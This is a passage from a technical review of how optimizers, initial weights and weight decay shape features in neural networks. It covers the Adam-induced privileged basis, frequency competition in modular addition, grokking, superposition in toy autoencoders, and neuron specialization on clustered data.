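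Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that test on a model with 12 million parameters. They measured excess kurtosis, which is close to zero when features point in arbitrary directions and large when a few coordinates dominate. Kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They didn't establish how Adam produces the effect.

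Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains that gradient descent and Adam differ because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient separately, and squaring doesn't commute with rotation. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, the part that decides which earlier words to use. The two models in each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the relevant weight products differed by 56 per cent.

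Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes its update equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions. It passes Singh's test, which suggests that it should reduce the dominant coordinates. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an excess kurtosis of 1,819 with Adam and 361 with Muon alone. Combining Muon with changes to the normalization and the embedding, which turns words into vectors, gave 0.04 in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The optimizer therefore accounts for much of the effect in these models, but not all of it.

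According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), SGD learns features one by one, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. The one-by-one learning seen with small initial weights therefore comes partly from gradient descent.

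## Modular addition: frequencies that compete for neurons

In the cases so far, neurons competed for features. When a network learns modular addition, features also compete within each neuron, and the starting weights largely determine which one wins. The task is to compute (x + y) mod p, the remainder after dividing x + y by p. Clocks do this with p = 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In most studies p is prime, and the network chooses one of p answers.

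### Adding numbers as angles

For p = 5, the numbers 0 to 4 can be placed on a circle, 72 degrees apart. Then 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, a full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 2, the remainder when 3 + 4 is divided by 5.

A network can use this by giving each candidate answer j the score cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p), which is highest for the right answer. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 2, consecutive numbers sit 144 degrees apart instead of 72. Frequencies k and p − k give the same wave, so there are (p − 1)/2 different ones. For 3 + 4 with p = 5, the scores are:

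| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough in principle to identify the right answer, but its margin over the second-best answer shrinks as p grows. With p = 23, the right answer scores 1 at any single frequency and the second-best scores 0.96. Summing the scores over all 11 frequencies gives 11 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

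A hidden neuron can produce such a wave. In the simplest network, a neuron has one input weight θ[x] for each number, so its weighted sum for a pair is θ[x] + θ[y], and one output weight ξ[j] for each answer. Suppose that both sets of weights are waves of the same frequency:

θ[x] = α cos(ωx + φ) and ξ[j] = β cos(ωj + ψ), with ω = 2πk/p

Here α and β are the magnitudes of the waves, and φ and ψ are their phases. If the neuron squares its weighted sum, the result contains the product 2θ[x]θ[y], which equals

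α² [cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ) + cos(ω(x − y))]

The first term depends only on the sum x + y, and its phase is 2φ. Multiplying it by output weights with ψ = 2φ gives the desired score, along with unwanted terms that depend on φ. Neurons with the same frequency but different phases can cancel the unwanted terms.

### One frequency per neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs for p = 23, using AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase, as the calculation above requires. Together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Within each frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, and all the neurons had similar magnitudes.

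Every neuron is therefore specialized, and every feature is duplicated about 47 times. Some of this duplication is necessary because, according to Marchetti and colleagues, a single layer of squaring neurons needs at least 66 of them to learn addition modulo 23 exactly, or six per frequency.

These neurons were ReLUs, which don't square their input. But a ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2, and the z/2 terms cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases, leaving only |z|/2. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with |z|, z² or z⁴ after training, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With z or z³, it fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance level.

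### The contest within a neuron

A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. He and colleagues analysed how one frequency takes over, using squaring neurons with small initial weights. While the weights are still small, the frequencies don't affect each other, for two reasons. First, the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p, so the residual is nearly constant. Second, a neuron's growth depends on the average of θ[x]θ[y]ξ[x + y] over all pairs (x, y), and any combination of different frequencies cancels out in that average.

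Let D = 2φ − ψ be the phase mismatch. Each frequency in each neuron then follows its own equations:

dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.) A frequency with D near zero grows fastest, and its phases align faster as it grows. If D is more than 90 degrees, the magnitudes shrink until the phases have turned enough to bring D down to 90.

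Growth accelerates so strongly that, in these equations, the magnitudes become infinite after a finite time. Suppose three frequencies in one neuron all start with α = β = c. Solving the equations gives:

| Initial mismatch | Time of takeoff, in units of 1/(pc) | Growth of β by time 0.62 | Extra initial magnitude needed to tie with the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.62 | unlimited | none |
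| 60° | 0.67 | about 10-fold | 8 per cent |
| 120° | 0.90 | about 2-fold | 45 per cent |

A modest advantage in magnitude can thus make up for a moderate mismatch, but a large mismatch requires a much larger advantage. All the times are proportional to 1/c, so halving all the initial weights doubles the times but doesn't change which frequency wins.

He and colleagues call this a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its initial magnitudes and mismatch. They proved that if the magnitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest mismatch wins with high probability.

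The same acceleration also operates between neurons. Squaring neurons often train badly because a few with well-aligned phases dominate the output before the rest have grown. ReLU neurons avoid this, but they are slightly less purely tuned to one frequency. Even when He and colleagues started each ReLU neuron with a single frequency, weak traces appeared at multiples of that frequency, such as frequencies 3 and 5 in a neuron that started with frequency 1.

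### How well the initial weights predict the winner

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the prediction for squaring neurons trained on the full table, under an approximation of training. The approximation holds the size of each neuron's weight vectors fixed while their directions change. Under it, each neuron ends with a single frequency with probability one, and random initialization makes every frequency equally likely to win.

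The result also explains why the 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Chance decides each neuron's frequency separately, and nothing in the early dynamics pushes neurons towards frequencies that others have missed. But with about 47 neurons per frequency on average, it's practically certain that every frequency will get at least one.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, tested such predictions neuron by neuron. They used 50 neurons with the GELU activation (a smooth relative of the ReLU) and p = 7, which gives only three frequencies. From the same initial weights, they ran normal training and a simplified set of equations in which neurons don't interact. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93 per cent of those it was the same in both runs. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. This is good evidence that the initial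 weights determine which frequency becomes dominant, though it comes from only about 25 neurons.

### When only a few frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a different outcome in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. Their network converts each input number into an embedding, a trainable vector of 128 coordinates, and passes the two embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. With p = 59, there are 29 possible frequencies. The random initial embedding contains all of them, but usually only three to five remained after training.

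Ding and colleagues measured each frequency's signal, its total squared magnitude across the embedding. Over 10 initial embeddings with 50 training runs each, the correlation between initial signal and survival rate was 0.85. A frequency whose signal they raised well above the rest survived nearly every time, and one whose signal they lowered far below the average rarely did.

Frequencies whose signal shrank more slowly in the first few steps also survived more often. A linear classifier that used the signal and its early rate of change predicted which frequencies survived with 83.8 per cent accuracy. If four of the 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none do is 86 per cent accurate, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the data contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors. The experiments that changed the signal are stronger evidence.

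The surviving frequencies also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from a trained network, it could no longer add. With two left, the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. They also started training with only one frequency in the embedding, and training restored others until there were four. When they started with the two frequencies that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, the network learned the task with only those two. When they started with two random ones, at least three frequencies survived.

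To describe the whole course of training, Ding and colleagues tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations of predators and prey. These contain a product xᵢxⱼ for every pair of signals. They fitted the data almost perfectly, but they had so many free coefficients that errors quickly built up when the researchers used them to simulate training. A linear equation worked better:

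dxᵢ/dt = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ

An L1 penalty could set most of the coefficients A to zero with little loss of accuracy. Some of the remaining coefficients were positive, and others were negative, meaning that one frequency held another back. The researchers fitted the coefficients to the first 1,000 steps of completed runs, so the equation summarizes the interactions but does not forecast them.

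### All frequencies or only a few

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | He and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequencies at the end | 11 of 11 | usually 3 to 5 of 29 |
| Input weights | separate for each neuron | one embedding shared by all neurons |
| Hidden neurons | 512 in one layer | 100 in each of two layers |
| Training data | all pairs | 80 per cent of pairs |
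| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Weight decay has the clearest effect. Ding and colleagues used a strong weight decay of 0.5, which at their learning rate shrinks every weight by 0.5% per step. Training lasted 30,000 steps, and a frequency that the gradient didn't reinforce would lose half its magnitude about every 140 steps. When they turned weight decay off, all the frequencies survived, but the network failed on unseen pairs. As they increased it, gradually fewer frequencies survived. At the learning rate He and colleagues used, the same weight decay would shrink the weights a hundred times more slowly.

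The shared embedding probably also affects which frequencies survive. In He and colleagues' network, a frequency that loses in one neuron can still win in another, but if a frequency disappears from a shared embedding, no neuron can use it. Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survived when they gave the embedding more coordinates, as one would expect if frequencies compete for space there.

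Width is a less likely explanation. A layer of 100 neurons would have room for 16 frequencies at six neurons each, although the figure of six applies to squaring neurons in a single layer. Neither study isolates the effect of the data split.

The training rule also influences how widely a network spreads its dependence over frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two networks trained with different rules for p = 31. It reports that both rely on a small set of frequencies, but one depends on more of them than the other.

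Networks can lose frequencies and still give the right answer, as long as a few remain. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons for p = 23, all with the same total weight. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11. Using every frequency gives the largest margin for a given amount of weight.

### Data that favour some frequencies

In these experiments the data treat all frequencies alike, so only the initial weights can favor one frequency over another. Kunin and colleagues changed the input so that the data could also favor some frequencies. The usual input for a number is one-hot, a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. They instead represented each number by shifting a fixed pattern by that many places. If the pattern contains some frequencies more strongly than others, Alternating Gradient Flows,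 the approximation for small initial weights, predicts that the network learns the strongest first.

The differences in speed can be large, because a dormant neuron's highest possible utility grows with the cube of the frequency's strength in the pattern. In one example, p was 20 and the pattern contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, so the highest utilities were in the ratio 64 to 8 to 1. A network of 18 neurons learned the three frequencies in that order. The loss dropped separately for each frequency, and the neurons formed groups by frequency. The data fixed the order, but each neuron's group still depended on the initial weights.

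### Weight decay and late generalization

If some pairs are missing from the training data, a network may learn all the training pairs early and start to answer the missing ones correctly only much later. Researchers call this grokking. He and colleagues produced it by training on 75 per cent of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0, and they divide the process into three stages:

1. The network memorizes the training pairs. Each neuron already has a leading frequency, but the missing data leave noise at the others. Test accuracy reaches about 70 per cent only because (x, y) and (y, x) give identical weighted sums, and most test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. On pairs without one, the network fails completely.
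2. The leading frequencies continue to grow while weight decay removes the other components. The test loss falls sharply.
3. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so small that weight decay dominates. It slowly removes what is left of the noise, and test accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) had earlier found a similar clean-up in a small transformer. The wave-based solution formed well before test performance improved, and weight decay then removed the memorized solution, which needed larger weights. The final frequencies played no part during memorization in that transformer, but they were already growing at that stage in He and colleagues' network. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that such clean-ups happen because, with enough data, a general solution needs smaller weights than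 memorizing does, so weight decay favours it.

Weight decay can also eliminate whole neurons. For an aligned frequency in a squaring neuron, the equations above reduce to roughly dβ/dt = 2pβ² − λβ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. The frequency grows only if β starts above λ/(2p). In the earlier example with two ReLU neurons, the faint copy survived weight decay because growth and decay were both proportional to size. Here growth is proportional to the square of the size, so any frequency that starts below the threshold decays to zero.

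Wang and colleagues observed this in a network of 2,000 neurons with p = 113. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were each dominated by one frequency. A tenth of the training pairs had random labels. Without weight decay, the network learned the random labels and got no test pairs right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it learned both the random labels and the addition rule, and at 0.0005 it learned only the rule. At 0.001, all the weights collapsed to zero.

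Stronger weight decay doesn't always make the neurons cleaner. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026), 512 neurons trained without a penalty showed no preference for particular frequencies. Strong weight decay produced groups of neurons that shared a frequency, but the groups were noisy and concentrated on a few low frequencies.

### An unusually tidy task

In modular addition, the possible features are frequencies, and all of them are known. When p is prime, they are also equally useful, because replacing every number x by kx turns frequency 1 into frequency k and preserves the addition rule. This fails when p is not prime. With p = 12, for example, frequency 2 puts 0 and 6 at the same point, so that frequency alone cannot be used to distinguish them. The frequencies are also uncorrelated over the full addition table, so they can grow independently. Features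 of images or text seldom have any of these properties.

The list of features can be derived from the data before training. Wang and colleagues obtained the waves from statistics of the training examples, then applied the same method to XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. For XOR, the method predicted square patterns of +1 and −1 instead of smooth waves, and the trained neurons developed those patterns. The method works because modular addition and XOR both have an exact symmetry.

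Even here, a neuron doesn't always end with one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that when p is at least 5, a network with a single ReLU neuron and no weight decay can fail because the neuron dies or memorizes one entry of the addition table. In the basic examples of both failures, the neuron's weights contain all frequencies equally. These failures have a positive probability under random initialization, but in Memana's construction the neuron starts out active for only one of the p² pairs, which is extremely unlikely for large p.

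A neuron with a perfectly clean frequency can also be hard to recognize from the inputs that activate it. Suppose p = 23 and a neuron has frequency 7 with its peak at 0. The numbers with the largest weights are 0, 10, 13, 3 and 20. They look arbitrary, but multiplying them by 7 modulo 23 gives 0, 1, 22, 21 and 2, which are all next to each other on the circle.

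## Small autoencoders: when one neuron carries several features

The networks that learned modular addition usually had room for more frequencies than they needed. When a layer has fewer neurons than there are features, some features must share neurons or be left out. Student networks narrower than their teachers, for example, spread the leftover features thinly over the whole layer. Researchers have studied which features share neurons and which are left out most closely in small autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input, because they can set how common and how important each feature is. In these networks, features can also end up sharing a neuron when there are more than enough neurons for each to have its own.

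### Squeezing features through fewer dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generated inputs with n features. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the strengths x₁ to xₙ into a vector h with only m coordinates, then reconstructs them:

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

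x′ᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The network stores feature i along the direction vᵢ and reads it back along the same direction. The loss is the sum of the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ.

Reading back one feature also picks up every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This is called interference. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias bᵢ removes small positive interference but also weakens the real signal.

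Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass 20 features through five dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. When all the features were always present, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs with exactly opposite directions. At higher sparsity the most important ones shared too, in more complicated arrangements. Without the ReLU, the network stored only five features at any sparsity.

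Shi and colleagues explain the effect of sparsity using an example with two features, A and B, and a single dimension. Suppose each feature is present at strength 1 in a fraction p of the inputs, independently of the other. The network can store A as +1 and B as −1. If only one is present, the ReLU recovers both values correctly. If both are present, which happens in a fraction p² of the inputs, they cancel out and both seem absent. Alternatively, the network can store only A and always output B's average.

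With p = 0.1 and equal importance, sharing costs 2p² = 0.02 and dropping B costs p(1 − p) = 0.09. If the importances differ, sharing is better when

I_B / I_A > p / (1 − 2p)

At p = 0.1, B must have at least an eighth of A's importance to be worth storing, and at p = 0.01 it must have about one per cent. If p is above a third, sharing the neuron is worse than dropping B, even when both features are equally important.

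Shi and colleagues describe another outcome, which Tom McGrath found in an exact calculation for a version without biases. When both features are common and important, their directions can end up pointing the same way, so the network confuses them.

### Dividing up the capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this trade-off into a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

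Cᵢ = |vᵢ|⁴ / [(vᵢ·v₁)² + (vᵢ·v₂)² + … + (vᵢ·vₙ)²]

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. It equals 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and ½ for each feature in an opposite pair of equal length. Five equally spaced directions in a plane get ⅖ each. The capacities add up to at most m.

When the loss is as low as possible, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't reduce it further. So for all features that share dimensions, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount even when the feature already has a full dimension. It gets no capacity if adding a little would reduce the loss by less than this amount even when the feature has none. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, because if each addition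 of capacity reduces the loss more than the last, the best division gives each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues solved a case in which the target is I₁x₁² + I₂x₂² + … + Iₙxₙ² and the network has fewer squaring neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴, is 3 for a bell curve and higher for sparse features. If k is above 3, the best capacities are

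Cᵢ = [(k − 1) Iᵢ/T − 2] / (k − 3)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The cutoff T takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. If k is 3 or less, no feature shares.

For example, a feature that is zero in 80 per cent of inputs and ±√5 in the rest has k = 5, so the formula becomes 2Iᵢ/T − 1. With four such features and two neurons, T can work out at 4:

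| Feature | Importance | Capacity | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 3.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving neuron 2 to feature 2 alone would raise the loss from 26 to 29.

Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with three neurons and six features, five of them equally important, and the results broadly matched the predicted boundaries. In this set-up, the sixth feature gets its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as the others, whatever the sparsity. How features share dimensions depends on the network. Elhage and colleagues' networks often split the features into small groups, such as pairs and triangles, that don't interfere with each other, whereas in the squaring network all the features that share dimensions form one large group.

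Capacity explains which features share dimensions, but not which neurons carry them. The squaring network's output is a sum of squares, so rotating its two neurons by 45 degrees leaves the output unchanged. After that rotation, both neurons in the table carry features 1, 2 and 3. Elhage and colleagues' hidden layer has no activation function, so any rotation of it also leaves the output unchanged.

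### Sharing by accident

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues described a different way for one neuron to come to carry several features. Their autoencoder resembles Elhage and colleagues', but it has at least as many neurons as features, no biases, and an L1 penalty on the hidden activity. Each training input contains exactly one feature.

Feature i starts with small random weights on all m neurons. Let wᵢₖ be its weight on neuron k and vᵢ the vector of all its weights. As long as other features don't interfere, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

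d|wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − |vᵢ|²) |wᵢₖ| − λ

up to constant factors, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Weights above λ/(1 − |vᵢ|²) therefore grow, and those below it shrink. Suppose λ = 0.01 and |vᵢ|² = 0.9. The threshold is then 0.1. As |vᵢ|² approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates larger and larger weights, until only one is left after a time of order 1/λ. This is usually the weight that started out largest.

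Two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron. For any given pair, the probability is 1/m. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1) / 2m

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 4,950/1,000, or about 5, although 900 neurons could stay empty.

The outcome depends on the signs of the two weights. If the signs are the same, each feature interferes with the other, training pushes both weights to shrink, and the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and the neuron continues to represent both. Half of the collisions should end this way, which gives about n²/4m shared neurons, or 2.5 in the example. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, for which the formula predicts from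 64 shared neurons down to 4. The measured numbers followed the predicted trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate.

The theory behind the formula is less complete. Lecomte and colleagues' proof of how quickly the weights become sparse covers only the case without interference, and they can't yet predict how often the largest initial weight stays the largest.

A reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on never showing two features together, and predicted that sharing would become much rarer if features appeared independently. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but argued that most pairs of unrelated features occur together very rarely. They had not varied how often features occur together. In the example with A and B, sharing adds 2p² to the loss when the two features can occur together. For rare features, this pushes only weakly toward separating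 them, and it would have to overcome an L1 penalty that holds unused weights at zero.

Without the L1 penalty, this hidden layer could be rotated freely, and every neuron would have some weight on every feature. The penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron, which removes duplicates but also makes chance collisions permanent. In a later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons' activity as another possible cause of one neuron carrying several features.

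They suggest a repair that they have not tested. One could copy a shared neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training. Each copy might then take over one of the two features.

### Equal loss with different neurons

Whether features share neurons can also depend on the training settings. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used a fixed random matrix to mix 512 features into 64 input numbers, then trained a network to recover the features. On average, eight features were present at a time. The network had 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons, enough for two per feature.

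Jermyn and colleagues tested each neuron on every feature, one at a time, and counted it as monosemantic if its strongest response made up more than 99.9 per cent of its total response. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't work out what these neurons computed, but the neurons don't look like the accidental pairs in Lecomte and colleagues' model.

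The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, which filter out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1:

1. At first no neuron is active, so the loss provides no gradient and training stalls.
2. Weight decay on the biases alone slowly moves them towards zero.
3. Once a neuron's bias is small enough for some inputs to activate it, the neuron starts to learn. At this point only strong inputs reach it, which favours responding to a single feature.
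4. Halfway through training, the researchers turn the weight decay off.

With this change, the networks became highly monosemantic even at low learning rates. The starting value didn't matter much as long as it was below about −√ε, where ε is the frequency of each feature. For ε = 1/64, −√ε is −0.125.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on the neurons' activity. Too strong a penalty hurt performance, and too weak a penalty left more neurons carrying several features. The network with negative starting biases had a lower loss than the best L1 network and was about as monosemantic. An L1 penalty changes which solution has the lowest total loss, while the starting biases only change which solution training finds.

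An L1 penalty made features share neurons less in Jermyn and colleagues' model, but it made some sharing permanent in Lecomte and colleagues' model. The difference probably comes from the data. Jermyn and colleagues' inputs contain several features at once, so sharing a neuron causes errors that training can correct.

Even in the cleanest networks, some neurons stayed shared, and there were almost exactly as many of them as inputs (33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Together they compute a linear correction to the output. Duplicating a feature was also useful, because two neurons are better than one at distinguishing a feature that is present from interference that resembles it. At the highest learning rate, the negative biases also left some neurons almost always inactive.

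Negative starting biases made the loss slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons, and improved it only when there were more neurons than features. Monosemantic neurons became rarer once more than about 16 features were present at a time, and almost none remained at 128. When the task was to compute the absolute values of the features, solutions with more monosemantic neurons had a lower loss, but reaching them reliably required a high learning rate or slower weight decay in addition to the negative biases.

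### When factors cannot vary freely

In these experiments the features occurred either independently or one at a time. Real features often depend on each other, which can make sharing a neuron more efficient even when there are neurons to spare. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell and colleagues (2024) studied factors that always have some value, such as an object's height and width. In their model, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant, and it can't be negative. The network uses as little energy as possible while still letting a linear readout recover the factors exactly. They compare the constraint against negative activity to a ReLU, and the energy penalty on the weights to weight decay.

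If the factors are statistically independent, the best code gives each neuron at most one factor. Dorrell and colleagues found the exact condition for any dataset, and it depends mainly on which combinations of extreme values occur. A small calculation shows why. Take two uncorrelated factors, s₁ and s₂, that average zero and range from −1 to 1. Compare two codes:

- Separate neurons carry s₁ and s₂. Each needs a constant of 1 to avoid negative activity, and the squared constants add up to 2.
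- Mixed neurons carry (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The constants they need depend on how low these two sums go.

The size of the weights and the energy due to variation are the same in both codes, so the better code is the one whose squared constants have the smaller sum. If the data include all four corners, (±1, ±1), each mixed neuron needs a constant of √2. The squares then add up to 4, which is more than for separate neurons. If the data consist only of (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), each mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1/√2, and the squares add up to 1, which is less than for separate neurons.

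In general, separate neurons are best for two such factors if a rubber band stretched around the data points in the plane never cuts inside the circle of radius 1. Factors can therefore depend on each other and still get separate neurons, as long as their extreme values occur in enough combinations. If the factors are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that units in sparse autoencoders also mix features when those features often occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90 per cent of inputs occur together in 81 per cent. In Elhage and colleagues' model, by contrast, sharing a neuron adds the least error when the features rarely occur together. A likely reason for the difference is that a sparse autoencoder has to limit how many units are active,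 and merging two features that usually occur together lets it use one unit instead of two.

### Telling the two routes apart

A neuron with weights of +1 on one feature and −1 on another looks the same whether the layer was short of room or the features collided by accident. The two explanations do predict different results if one makes the layer wider. For 100 features that occur one at a time:

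| Neurons | Shared neurons due to lack of room | Expected shared neurons due to accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | none needed | about 25 |
| 1,000 | none needed | about 2.5 |
| 2,500 | none needed | about 1 |
| 10,000 | none needed | about 0.25 |

If neurons share features because the layer has too few neurons, the sharing should end once there are as many neurons as features. Accidental sharing becomes unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, so removing it by widening the layer takes many more neurons.

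Retraining from new random weights could also help show whether features share a neuron by accident or because the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Accidental pairs should change at random from run to run. If the layer has too few neurons and the features differ in importance, roughly the same features should share neurons each time, though the pairings may differ. The test is less useful when all the features are equally important, because chance then decides which features share neurons in both cases.

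Shi and colleagues define the packing degree of a single trained layer as the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can read back accurately, divided by the number of dimensions. It is 2 for A and B in one dimension, and about 0.005 for 1,000 neurons with two or three accidental pairs. A value above 1 shows that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions, but it doesn't show what caused this during training. Measuring it requires a list of the features, which exists for toy models but not for most real networks.

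Lecomte and colleagues did not settle whether the final weights alone can ever distinguish the two routes. In their September 2026 review, Shi and colleagues concluded that both routes occur in toy models, but that nobody had measured how much each contributes in a trained model. They also found no reported packing degree for any trained network they surveyed.

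## Clustered data, with and without a router

In the small autoencoders, every feature mattered whenever it was present, but in many tasks a feature matters for only some inputs. The data for such tasks fall into clusters, each with its own rule, and a network has to learn both which cluster an input belongs to and what that cluster's rule is. Some networks have a router, a separate part that sends each input to a particular group of neurons. A plain layer has no router, but training can still divide the clusters among its neurons.

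### A plain layer with 25 clusters

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained plain networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on 25 clusters. Each input has 60 coordinates. The first 25 identify the cluster. In cluster c, coordinate c is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 are random numbers with standard deviation 1. The target in cluster c is a simple function, such as a cubic or a sine, of only one of them, coordinate 25 + c. The last ten coordinates are irrelevant. The networks never receive the cluster labels.

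Let μ_c be the direction of cluster c's centre and v_c the direction that determines its target. A neuron's specialization score is

S = the largest value, over all clusters c, of √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / |w|

This is the overlap between the weight vector w and the plane that contains μ_c and v_c. The researchers counted a neuron as specialized if S was at least 0.9, which leaves up to 19 per cent of its squared length for other directions. If h is the neuron's activity, its monosemanticity score is

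M = (average of h² in its own cluster) / (sum of the averages of h² in all 25 clusters)

A neuron that is equally active in every cluster scores 0.04.

A specialized neuron need not be monosemantic. If all its weight is on coordinate 26, which determines the target in cluster 1, S is 1 but M is only 0.04, because that coordinate varies equally in every cluster. Adding a weight three times as large on coordinate 1 and a bias of −2 makes the weighted sum average 1 in cluster 1 and −2 elsewhere. A ReLU neuron with these weights is active on about 83 per cent of the inputs from cluster 1 and 3 per cent of the others, and M rises to about 0.9.

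The researchers compared four activation functions. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one to get the gate, and multiplies the gate by the other sum, the value. Both of the neuron's weight vectors have to line up with the same cluster.

| Activation | Active neurons | Specialized, as a share of active neurons | Mean M of specialized neurons | Test error |
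| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 0.65 | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 0.44 | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 0.95 | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 0.67 | 0.005 |

A neuron counts as active if it belongs to the smallest set of neurons that accounts for 99.9 per cent of the layer's total weight, counting input and output weights together. The ReLU layer has the lowest percentage of specialized neurons but the highest number, about 610 compared with 335 for GELU, 180 for ReGLU and 144 for SwiGLU. When the researchers randomly redrew the directions of the trained weights, almost no neurons passed the threshold.

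ReGLU neurons respond most exclusively, probably because a ReLU gate closes completely, while the smooth functions in GELU and SwiGLU let a little signal through. But the SwiGLU network has the lowest test error. The scores also depend on the data. In a second experiment with 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, where the centres were no longer at right angles, the mean M of specialized ReLU neurons was 0.97.

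### A random choice for each neuron

Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that neurons specialize early in training on a simplified version of this task. The inputs have two coordinates per cluster, the clusters may overlap, and the target in every cluster is the same cubic polynomial of v_c·x. The ReLU neurons start with tiny input weights and zero output weights.

1. As in other networks with small initial weights, the neurons barely influence each other at first.
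2. Each neuron's output weight takes the sign of the average product of the target and the neuron's activity.
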